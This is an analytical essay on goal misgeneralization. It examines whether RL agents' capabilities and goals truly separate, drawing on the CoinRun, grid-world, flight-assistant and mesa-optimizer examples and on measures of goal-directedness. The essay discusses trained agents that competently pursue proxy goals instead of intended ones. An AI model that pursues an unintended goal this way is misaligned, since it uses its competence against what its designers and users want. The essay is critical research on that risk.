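# Goal misgeneralization as evidence that capabilities and goals come apart

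## What it would mean for capabilities and goals to come apart

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. They put the coin at the far right end of every training level. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else, it still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

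Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. It occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward still acts competently in a setting unlike its training, but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Such results are often cited as evidence that an AI system's capabilities (what it can do) and its goals (what it uses them for) are separate things, so that the capabilities can carry over to a new setting when the goal does not. The CoinRun agent clearly kept some skill and missed the coin, but we can't tell from its scores whether it has a skill and a goal that exist separately from each other.

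### Rewards, policies and new settings

Most of the agents in these experiments learn by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over a very large number of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a *policy*, the learned rule that turns observations into actions.

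*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) stresses that a system's output no longer depends on its training objective once training has finished. The output depends instead on whatever rule training left behind, and several rules may have earned the same reward. For example, "run to the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" produce the same movements in every level where the coin sits at the right-hand end, so no amount of reward from such levels can distinguish the rule the designers intended from the other. Reaching the coin is the *intended goal*, and reaching the end of the level is a *proxy goal*, meaning a different goal that earned about as much reward in training.

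Capabilities and goals separate only *out of distribution*, in situations that differ systematically from those in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do clearly worse on the intended goal than the best possible agent. Suppose that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, that total reward in a level always lies between 0 and 1, and that training reliably finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best achievable. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 1 unit of reward on each distinguishing level and none on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, this policy is within the allowed margin, and training can end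 with the wrong goal even though a few levels distinguish it from the intended one. The theorem shows only that this can happen; how likely it is depends on which rules the network learns most easily.

An agent may also fail out of distribution because it stops acting competently at all, which is called *capability misgeneralization*. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues count it as a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization when it misses the coin but reaches the end. They think goal misgeneralization is more dangerous, since an incompetent agent risks only accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its competence to reach arbitrarily bad states. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent that coherently does the wrong thing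 can get far less reward than one that does nothing.

Goal misgeneralization also requires that the reward was correct. If designers reward the wrong thing and the agent does it, the fault lies in their specification, and the failure is called specification gaming. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback was correct for the situations that training covered but left open what to do in others.

### Where the distinction came from

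Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the idea to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who in 2018 distinguished *benign* failures, in which a system performs poorly in a new situation, from *malign* ones, in which it still competently pursues an unintended goal. A year later, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the malign case. They considered trained networks that are themselves *optimizers*, meaning that they search through possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the network. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

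Their toy example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, but in these mazes a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would give the same totals. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate reliably to the red objects. They write that its capabilities "might generalize while its objective does not".

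This account assumes that goal and skill are separate, with a search procedure and an objective that guides the search. Hubinger and colleagues add that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. An observer can still assign the cap a "behavioural objective", their term for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize, even if it is only the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap. So finding an objective that fits an agent's behaviour is weak evidence that the agent contains an objective.

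In a short companion note, *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed that robustness to new situations has two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", where most people had treated it as a single quantity. On this view, more robustness is not always better, because for some systems total confusion in a new situation would be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Mikulik conceded that the two axes had no obvious grounding in measurable quantities. A commenter on the note gave a clear example of capabilities failing alone, in robots that plan by searching for movements that score well on a hand-written reward. In new surroundings they often do badly because the search gets too hard, while the reward stays the same. The two are easy to distinguish here because people wrote the reward and the search separately, which nobody does for a learned policy.

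*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) has the same difficulty. It defines an agent as capability robust if it "performs well on its behavioral objective" outside training. A reader asked what counts as "well", which matters because if we infer the objective closely enough from an agent's behaviour, every agent performs well on it, even the bottle cap.

The first experiments appeared in 2021 in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey described "objective robustness failures". By the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues had adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. The definition that Shah and colleagues use is looser, requiring only behaviour that fits a goal, without any internal search or internal representation of one. This made the phenomenon much easier to demonstrate, but it also means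 that a demonstration doesn't establish that the agent has a distinct goal. An agent that goal-misgeneralizes in the 2022 sense behaves as though it has such a goal but may not have one, whereas a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective has one by definition.

### Three claims and a rival reading

"Capabilities and goals come apart" can therefore express claims of very different strength.

*Behavioural separation* is the weak claim that in the new setting a score for skill stays high while a score for the intended goal falls. Supporting it requires measuring both scores in the same test. For the CoinRun agent, they might be the share of levels it gets through alive and the share in which it picks up the coin. The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of scores. Someone who counts finding coins as the relevant skill will describe the same runs as a failure of capability, because the agent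 never learned to look for coins. The runs are consistent with that description, though it is less natural given how much the agent can still do.

*Internal separation* is the stronger claim that different parts of the network carry the goal and the skill, so that either can change without the other. Evidence for this has to come from intervention, because observing behavior cannot establish it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a policy does not split uniquely into a planning algorithm and a reward function, and that a preference for simple explanations does not single out the true split either. The paper is about inferring people's preferences from their behavior, but the result applies to any policy whose degree of rationality is unknown. One test is to alter some of the network's *activations*, the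 numbers it computes while processing an input, and check whether the agent now heads for a different target as skillfully as before. The evidence would be stronger if another change impaired the agent's movement but not its choice of target. Decoding the target's position from the activations is weaker evidence, since a network can carry information that has no effect on its actions.

The strongest claim is that the agent has *general skill*, meaning that the same competence would serve many other goals, including ones it never trained on. An agent that researchers can steer from the top corner of a maze to the bottom corner has something like a movable target, but it may only be skilled at getting to corners. Researchers can test for more general skill by *retargeting* the agent, which means making it use its existing skill to reach a different target, either by editing its activations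 or by briefly training it further. The new targets have to be unlike the old one, such as keeping away from an object the agent used to collect. The test also requires a comparison with a fresh network learning the same task from scratch. The wider the range of targets on which the trained agent is much quicker, the more general its skill. If its head start vanishes as soon as the target stops resembling the old one, most of what looked like general skill was specific to the old task.

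A rival reading conflicts with all but the weakest of these claims. On this reading, skill and target are both *context-bound heuristics*, learned responses that join a cue to an action and work only where the cue means what it meant in training. The CoinRun agent might have learned to jump when an obstacle is near and to go right when the way is clear. "Go right" would then be both a way of moving and a destination. The goal of reaching the end of the level would be an observer's summary of many such responses, and the network would not store a goal separately from the skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues touch on this contrast when they compare goal misgeneralization with shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that merely happened to go with the right answer. They write that research on goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut *reward functions* rather than shortcut *policies*,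 whereas the rival reading places the shortcut in the policy.

Barnett (2020), in *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search*, worked this out for an imaginary spacecraft that learns to land on a pad. Two flags mark a real landing pad, but during training every pad is also red. The agent that results has three rules:

- if red ground is to the left, fire the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%;
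- if red ground is to the right, fire the left at 50% and the right at 45%;
- if red ground is directly below, fire both at 35%.

These rules don't search or compare outcomes, and they contain no objective. Yet if the real pad is blue and some crater is red, the craft steers competently into the crater. Judged by behaviour alone, this is as clear a case of goal misgeneralization as the CoinRun agent's, so a separation between capabilities and goals in an agent's behaviour is not enough to rule out that the agent is only following heuristics.

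In the discussion below the post, Hubinger objected that once such an agent's rules call on powerful subroutines, it is still an optimizer, with an objective specified by a list of cases. He also doubted, though he said he was somewhat unsure, that agents without search could become capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that one can always invent an objective to fit an agent, and that an objective that needs many special cases explains no more than the agent's own program. Barnett seems right on this narrow point. Saying that the lander "maximizes nearness to red ground" adds nothing to its three rules, and it would mislead anyone who looked inside the lander for a part that does the maximizing.

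The lander's goal and skill are still partly separable. Changing "red" to "blue" in all three rules would make it land on the blue pad with the same thruster settings. But no change of colour would make it hover, or circle the pad before landing, because the thruster settings themselves only work for landing on something. A real network could well be similar, with a target that can be changed only within a narrow range and a skill that works only for targets of one kind. The claims above and the rival reading are therefore better seen as two ends of a scale.

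### A case where goal and skill are separate by construction

It helps to have one system in which the separation is beyond doubt. Shah and colleagues describe one in an appendix, and it involves no neural network. A traveller, Alice, wants an assistant to book her flights. The assistant describes every flight by three features: its cost, its number of stops, and whether any part of it is at night (1 if so, 0 if not). It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and books the flight with the highest total. In symbols, from a list *x* it picks

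argmax over flights in *x* of θ · φ(flight),

where φ(flight) is the list of three features and θ the list of three weights. Learning consists of looking for weights that reproduce the choices Alice made in the past.

Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she prefers cheap flights, dislikes night flights and strongly dislikes stops. The assistant happens to find [1, −5, 2], which penalizes stops just as heavily but rewards high prices and night travel. The table gives the scores for the two training choices. Alice picked the first flight listed in each. Flights G and H are an invented test case.

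| Choice | Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with true weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | A | 7 | 0 | 1 | **−10** | **9** |
| | B | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| | C | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | D | 8 | 0 | 1 | **−11** | **10** |
| | E | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| | F | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |
| Test | G | 4 | 0 | 0 | **−4** | 4 |
| | H | 9 | 0 | 1 | −12 | **11** |

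In training, both sets of weights pick A and then D, so the assistant reproduces Alice's choices perfectly. Each time, Alice took the only flight without a stop, and a heavy penalty on stops leads to that choice almost regardless of the other weights. The training choices require only that 3θ_cost ≥ θ_stops, that θ_night ≥ θ_cost + θ_stops, and that θ_cost + θ_night ≥ θ_stops. With θ_stops at −5, the weight on cost can be anything from −5/3 upwards, given a suitable weight on night flights, so two correct demonstrations don't even determine whether the weight on cost is positive or negative.

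When the assistant chooses between two non-stop flights, G and H, its weights lead it to book H, while Alice's would lead her to take G, a cheap daytime flight. In Shah and colleagues' own test, it also picks the available flight Alice would like least. The assistant is still competent, since it reads the features correctly and finds the highest score on the list.

Here goal and skill are separate in the full internal sense. The goal is three numbers, the skill is a search through a list, and we can change the numbers without changing the search. With the weights [−1, −5, −3], the assistant books G. With [1, 0, 0], it finds the most expensive flight, though nobody trained it to. We know this because we can read the program. We couldn't tell from the bookings alone, because an assistant that looks for the *lowest* total under the weights [−1, 5, −2] makes exactly the same choices as one that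 looks for the highest under [1, −5, 2]. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity.

Even this skill is only partly general. Shah and colleagues note that no setting of the weights will make the assistant choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because the system has no feature that counts them. And because the score is a plain weighted sum, no setting can make the assistant prefer the middle-priced of three otherwise identical flights to both of the others. The assistant can serve any goal that can be written as three weights, but no others. When someone shows that a trained network can be retargeted, we should also ask which features its goals can depend on and how those features can be combined.

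Training a neural network does not guarantee a layout like the assistant's. In the framework Shah and colleagues use, training scores a network only on its outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training input get the same score, even if they work differently inside. Which one training produces depends on the biases of the architecture and the learning algorithm, and partly on chance, such as the random initial weights. A network trained on Alice's two bookings could learn something like a weight vector and a search, or it could equally learn the rule "take the flight without stops", which gets both bookings right but contains no weight on cost or night travel that anyone could change.

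## How researchers decide that an agent has a goal and a capability

Because behaviour doesn't reveal how a network works inside, researchers need a criterion for saying that it has a goal, and two of the 2022 papers each supply one. Langosco and colleagues count a policy as goal-directed when assuming that it pursues some goal predicts its movements better than assuming that it follows a set of fixed reactions. Shah and colleagues define a goal as any task that the network's behaviour solves, and a capability as any task that the network could be made to perform with brief tuning. Neither criterion requires that a part of the network represent the goal.

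### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues take their criterion from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which formalizes an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that people can explain a system mechanically or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that which explanation works better depends on the system. "It wants to reach the ground" explains a falling stone poorly, because it doesn't account for the curve of the fall, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

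Orseau and colleagues turned this into a contest between two statistical predictors. Let τ stand for a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did in one run. In the notation of Langosco and colleagues, the agent predictor gives it the probability

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p_agt(τ | R).

For every reward function R on a list, this takes the probability that an agent pursuing R would have produced the run, weights it by the prior plausibility η_agt(R), and adds up the results. The device predictor does the same for a list of devices d, which are fixed rules from local observations to actions:

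p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p_dev(τ | d).

If both explanations start out equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new setting and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its runs there. If reward is low but p_dev(τ) is greater on average, it is a capability failure. The same calculation ranks the candidate goals by how well each explains the run.

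The definition does not measure skill separately from goals. A run gets a high agent probability when it leads fairly efficiently to some goal on the list, so the score for competence already presupposes a goal. The run does not have to be very efficient. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away and was still classified as an agent.

### The grid-world test

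Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a fixed training start and a fixed training goal. They produced four kinds of path, each from a randomly chosen starting square:

- *in distribution*: the shortest path to the training goal, with the goal still there;
- *goal misgeneralization*: the shortest path to the training goal, although the goal is now elsewhere;
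- *capability failure*: 50 random moves, except that if the walker happens on the shortest path from the training start to the training goal, it follows that path to the end;
- *robust*: the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is.

The list of reward functions had one entry for each accessible square, plus one for the current goal, all equally weighted. The agent for each reward function took a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise, and the calculation averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

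The first two columns of figures below are the published negative log probabilities, where lower means a better prediction. The odds are calculated from the difference between the two columns, assuming natural logarithms.

| Kind of path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Odds of agent to device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 | above 0.9999 |
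| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 | above 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 1 to 20 | 0.047 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 | above 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing case, the difference is 15.9, and e^15.9 is about 8 million. For the incompetent case, it is −3, which gives 1 / (1 + e³), or 0.047. The paper reports 0.0674, which requires a difference of about −2.6. Rounding explains the mismatch, because two figures rounded to 72 and 69 could be anywhere from 2 to 4 apart.

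The definition therefore sorts all four cases as intended, but the incompetent case is much closer than the others. A predictor that gave each of the four possible moves a probability of one quarter would score 50 × log 4, or 69.3, on a 50-step walk. The devices scored 69, barely better than chance, and won only because the agents did slightly worse. The label "device" here means little more than that the walk was not heading for anything on the list. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random moves, with a probability of 0.08 for agent.

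Simple rules, not trained networks, generated all four kinds of path in this test, and Langosco and colleagues wrote the misgeneralizing rule to resemble what their trained maze agents had done. The result shows that the formula can distinguish idealized versions of the two failures, but not that any trained agent exhibits either one. Langosco and colleagues did not compute the two probabilities for CoinRun or their other video games, so the label "goal-directed" for those agents is based on observing their behavior. They concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

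### Would a richer heuristic count as an agent?

The devices in the grid world, which acted by reflex, were a weak comparison for the goal-seeking agents. A device observed only the kind of square directly ahead of it (empty, wall, start or goal), in the direction of its last move, whereas the agents had their row and column. A win for the agents could therefore be due to their goal or to this information about their position.

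A policy could be just a table with one entry per square, such as "in row 7, column 12, go up". If the entries happen to lead to the old goal by the shortest route, the table produces the same misgeneralizing paths. Because the formula takes only the path as input, it classifies the table as an agent at odds of 8 million to 1, even though the table is a collection of 400 context-bound heuristics.

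Adding such tables to the list of devices would not change the conclusion much. Suppose a path has 20 steps, never crosses the same square twice, and has only one best move at each step. If all tables are equally plausible beforehand, the chance that a table contains the right 20 entries is (1/4)^20, or about 1 in a trillion. The corresponding chance for the agent explanation is about 1 in 8,400, which combines a chance of about 1 in 400 of having the right goal with a factor of 1/21 from averaging over ε. The method therefore favours the agent explanation by more than 100 million to one, even if a table produced the path, because it favours the more compact description.

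The test can also mistake an agent with a goal for a device. Suppose a walker in an empty room of 400 squares goes ten steps right to the wall and then ten steps up into the corner. If the walker is an agent heading for the corner, the probability of this path is the product of the same factors of 1/400 and 1/21, and another 1/2 for each of the first ten steps, because going up would have been just as short. That is about 1 in 8.6 million, and other goals add almost nothing. If it is a device, it needs only two habits, "keep going while the way is clear" and "turn up when the wall blocks the way right". Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices gives these habits a probability of about 1 in 774,000. The test therefore favors the device explanation by 11 to 1, even if the walker had planned its route to the corner.

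Orseau and colleagues give AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without search, as an example of a system that invites talk of goals. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. They also point out that if the devices included every possible program, weighted by length, some would be interpreters that run agents. Describing an agent as a device would then add at most the fixed length of such an interpreter, so the agents' advantage could not grow without limit.

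A later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), leaves out the devices and compares the hypothesis that a system is optimizing a given utility function, at whatever level of competence fits best, with the hypothesis that it acts at random. Its example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the goal hypothesis predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for the random hypothesis, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse with the two reflexes "smell on the left, go left" and "smell on the right, go right" would get the same score. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would too, because the measure ignores whether a system maximizes or minimizes the utility.

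The measures are meant to test when attributing goals to an agent helps predict its behavior, and none of this makes them wrong for that purpose. But a high score does not rule out the rival interpretation that the policy is a set of heuristics tied to particular contexts.

### Capability as what brief tuning can elicit

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that applied beyond reinforcement learning. On their account, a model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with the effort of learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the task well in that setting without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, three things hold:

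- the model's capabilities include those needed for the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Under these definitions, a goal is a capability that the model displays without any tuning. A model can still be capable of tasks that it doesn't perform without tuning, but its goals and capabilities are not separate components. It has many goals at once, because many descriptions fit the same behaviour. Even aimless twitching would count as a goal that the model pursues competently. To exclude such cases, Shah and colleagues add that the goal should be a "non-trivial task", but they give no test for triviality.

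They took the idea of capability from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which examined whether Codex, a code-writing model, was unable to write good code or merely not writing it. Chen and colleagues gave Codex programming problems preceded by three solved examples. It wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since better prompts elicited better code, they concluded that the model was capable of writing better code and was therefore misaligned. They acknowledged that the buggy examples might have confused the model, leaving it incapable of writing good code after such a prompt, but thought this unlikely to matter much because its training data contained plenty of poor code.

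Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model be capable of carrying out the intended goal in the test setting, a condition they present as an improvement on Langosco and colleagues' version, which lacks it. A misgeneralizing model is by definition not carrying out that goal, so it can count as capable only if brief tuning would redirect it to that goal. Every true case of goal misgeneralization, in this sense, is therefore one in which retargeting works for at least one new target. Citing such cases as evidence that agents can be retargeted is circular unless somebody has done the tuning.

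Shah and colleagues report no such tuning test for their deep-learning examples. For the flight-booking assistant, they stipulate that changing its three weights counts as quick tuning. They do train some agents on more varied levels, including in their own version of CoinRun, and these pursue the intended goal. But these agents are newly trained, so their success doesn't show that a little tuning would have made the original agent behave the same way. The closest they come to a tuning test is an agent that learns continually in a small world where trees regrow faster when more of them are standing. It first learns to cut trees down too fast, destroys nearly all of them, and eventually learns to cut sustainably. It recovers only after a long period of almost no reward, and they don't compare it with a fresh network starting from the same bare landscape.

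The examples do show that parts of the skill survive. Shah and colleagues' list of retained capabilities includes "dodging monsters" and "performing arithmetic", which can be observed in the agent's behaviour without fine-tuning. An agent with those abilities would quite plausibly learn the intended task quickly. Even if it did, the result would cover only one target, and a closely related one, because the intended task is what earned the reward all along. We also could not infer from success whether fine-tuning had altered a stored goal or rewritten many small responses, because it can change weights throughout a network.

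Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional and hope for a better one. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin observe that evaluating capabilities is becoming a field of its own, but that nobody had examined what it means for a model to have one.

### Does the verdict depend on the observer?

Orseau and colleagues call agency "relative" in their subtitle, and one of their examples shows that classifying a system as an agent can depend on the observer's assumptions. In the example, a system heads for one balloon, then changes course and goes to another. If the candidate agents each keep one goal throughout, the agent explanation scores 92.1 and the device explanation 64.5. Lower scores are better, so the method classifies the system as a device. If the candidates also include agents that occasionally switch goals, the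 agent score for the same path drops to 30.3, and the method classifies the system as an agent with near certainty. Langosco and colleagues left goal-switching out of their version of the method.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) similarly argues that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, without revealing any underlying property of the system.

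In one of their weaker arguments, they imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every route is equally good, and object that the mouse then counts as pursuing cheese whatever it does. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero whenever a system's choices cannot affect the utility, which seems right. The argument from granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to hunger, and each of these descriptions can be made more specific without limit. Further tests can rule out some of these descriptions, but only ones that somebody has thought to list. The same is true of the proxy goals of misgeneralizing agents, where "the old goal square" is one description among many.

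Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against looking for goals inside networks. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of random points, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then used a second classifier, called a probe, to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear probes both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the probes may be at fault, but they think the deeper reason is that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can realize the same goal in too many ways.

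The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A network's weights and architecture together determine all its outputs. If the two tasks require different outputs, the weights contain the information about which task the network learned, and anyone could extract it by running the network on points from both tasks and comparing its performance. If one network would do equally well on both tasks, there was no difference in goal. The chance-level scores therefore show only that these probes could not read the information from raw weights. That is unsurprising if the networks had hidden layers, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the output, so many arrangements of the weights produce the same function.

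The experiment also doesn't directly test whether goals and capabilities are separable. The networks sort points and take no actions, so "goal" here means only the task that a network was trained on. Internal separation is also a property of a single network, so it could hold in all 1,000 networks even if the part that carries the goal were in a different place in each. A probe trained across networks would then find nothing. Intervening on one agent's activations avoids this problem, and where the agent goes afterward doesn't depend on anyone's prior over goals.

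### Goals, habits and new information

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish a goal's form from its meaning, which clarifies part of this dispute. A goal's form is how a system represents it and combines it with other representations. They take its meaning to be a preference ordering over policies. Two reward functions that assign different numbers can have the same meaning, as when one is double the other. Behavioural definitions like those above concern meaning, and can at best establish which ordering a policy fits. No behavioural score can settle whether goals and capabilities are separate inside the agent, because that is a question about form, and many forms can share one meaning.

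Abel and Ho describe an old test from animal psychology. Experimenters train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps going there, they call the behaviour a habit. By this standard, the misgeneralizing agent in the grid world seems to be acting out of habit, because it returns to the old square after the goal has moved. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, it is a goal-directed agent with the wrong goal.

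The comparison is slightly unfair to the walker, because the rat gets some experience of the change, whereas researchers usually test a trained policy with its weights frozen. Moving the water also tests only whether the rat's goal is water. If a policy's goal were the old square, moving the reward would give it no reason to go elsewhere. To test for that goal, experimenters would have to make the square worthless, allow a little retraining, and see whether the policy gave it up faster than a habit would fade. *Discovering Agents* sets a stricter standard, requiring an agent to adapt its policy when the effects of its actions change. A thermostat is not an agent by this standard, because it does not adapt when it is wired to a heater that now cools the room. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning would change only if somebody retrained them, so the paper treats the training process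 as an agent.

Abel and Ho suggest that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour may be that goals combine with knowledge about the world to guide behaviour flexibly. Goals also combine with each other, which is different from combining the behaviours they lead to. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that can take two routes to a big cheese, one by way of a small blue piece and the other by way of a small pink one. Given the combined goal of getting all three pieces, a rat that plans will find a new route that passes both small ones. Averaging the two old routes might take it straight to the big cheese and miss both small pieces.

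## CoinRun: the agent that runs past the coin

Langosco and colleagues infer from the CoinRun agent's behavior in tests that it has a goal. Those tests measured less than most summaries suggest, and a set of heuristics would explain some of the results at least as well as a goal-directed skill would.

### The game and the training

CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of *Sonic*. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presented it as a way to test whether agents can play levels they did not see in training. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can train an agent on as many levels as they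 like and test it on new ones of the same kind.

Langosco and colleagues used a later version of the game in which the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. They trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent is an image-processing neural network with two outputs. The *actor* chooses the next action, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. The network has no memory and receives one frame at a time, so its policy is a fixed rule for choosing an action from a single frame. If it has a goal, it must choose each action toward it from the current frame, without a remembered plan.

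For the test, they moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. They did not train the agent any further.

### How often the agent misses the coin

The agent gets many coins by accident because they lie on its way to the right, although Langosco and colleagues write that it "generally ignores the coin completely". In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the same number of levels and time steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, whatever was on the screen, got the coin in 55.50%.

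If both policies played 50,000 levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is more than ten times its standard error, so luck in the choice of levels doesn't explain it. But the gap doesn't show that the coin attracts the trained agent. An agent that avoids monsters and lava survives longer and so runs into more coins, which is the explanation Armstrong and colleagues find plausible.

Making the coin invisible gives a better comparison, because it removes the coin's influence without changing the agent's skill. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would touch it anyway. Their agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level slightly less often than this baseline predicts. This suggests that the agent is weakly attracted to the coin, but the rate would also fall if the agent died or got stuck more often, because a level only counts as goal misgeneralization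 if the agent reaches the end.

Shah and colleagues made the same comparison with an agent of their own and found almost no pull. It earned nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not. The two agents differ in several ways:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 100,000 | about 100 million |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Memory | none | a recurrent layer of 256 units |
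| Position of the moved coin | any accessible place | a random distance along the level, on the first solid surface below |

Shah and colleagues also averaged over ten random seeds and used the best-scoring version of the network from each training run. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know which, if any, explains the difference. The replication shows that the failure isn't due to a lack of memory or a shortage of levels, since an agent with memory and a thousand times as many levels still ran to the end.

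Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the original experiment, and that one of the original researchers confirmed using a different baseline. The 41% they found is therefore not an estimate of the original experiment's miss rate.

### What the retained skill rests on

Rohin Shah, the first author of the replication, commented on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the experiment. He especially liked the CoinRun example because it was "particularly clear" that the capabilities were robust and the objective was not. Shah and colleagues' videos support this. Their own agent dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end without the coin, and stays there until time runs out.

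The published measurements are less clear. Showing that capabilities and goals separate in behaviour requires scoring both skill and the intended goal on the same test. Langosco and colleagues measured goal misgeneralization on levels with moved coins, but they measured capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck, on the training environments, where the coin is usually at the end. This doesn't invalidate the result, because in every case of goal misgeneralization the agent also got through a test level alive. But a level stops when the agent touches the coin, so we can't tell how it would have handled the rest of the many levels in which it did so by accident. Knowing how often the random right-moving policy reaches the end would also show how much skill the task takes, but Armstrong and colleagues report only how often it gets the coin.

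A more serious limitation is that the test changes so little. The agent still starts on the left and faces the same kinds of obstacles, with the same graphics and controls. Clearing them takes the same skill as in ordinary CoinRun levels, which the game's designers made simple enough that agents with sufficient training learn to play nearly all of them well. Because moving the coin changes only the cue relevant to the target, the experiment was much more likely to reveal a failure in the agent's goal than in its ability to clear obstacles.

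In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues give an example of the opposite, which they present as a capability failure. They change the contrast in the agent's view of the game, so the obstacles no longer look as they did in training, though the level and the coin are the same. CoinRun agents therefore show either kind of failure, depending on what the experimenters change. The moved-coin result doesn't show that skills are generally more robust than goals.

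"Run right and clear the obstacles" may also be one thing or two. Jumping right over a pit both avoids a danger and makes progress towards the end, so on the heuristic reading "right" is part of every response. Researchers could separate the skill from the direction by starting the character at the right-hand end and testing whether it can clear the same obstacles while moving left. The 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* mentions a related ambiguity between "always travel right" and "go to the end of the level". Both work equally well in training, but they might differ if the agent started elsewhere or the level didn't end at the right-hand edge. None of the CoinRun experiments tried these changes.

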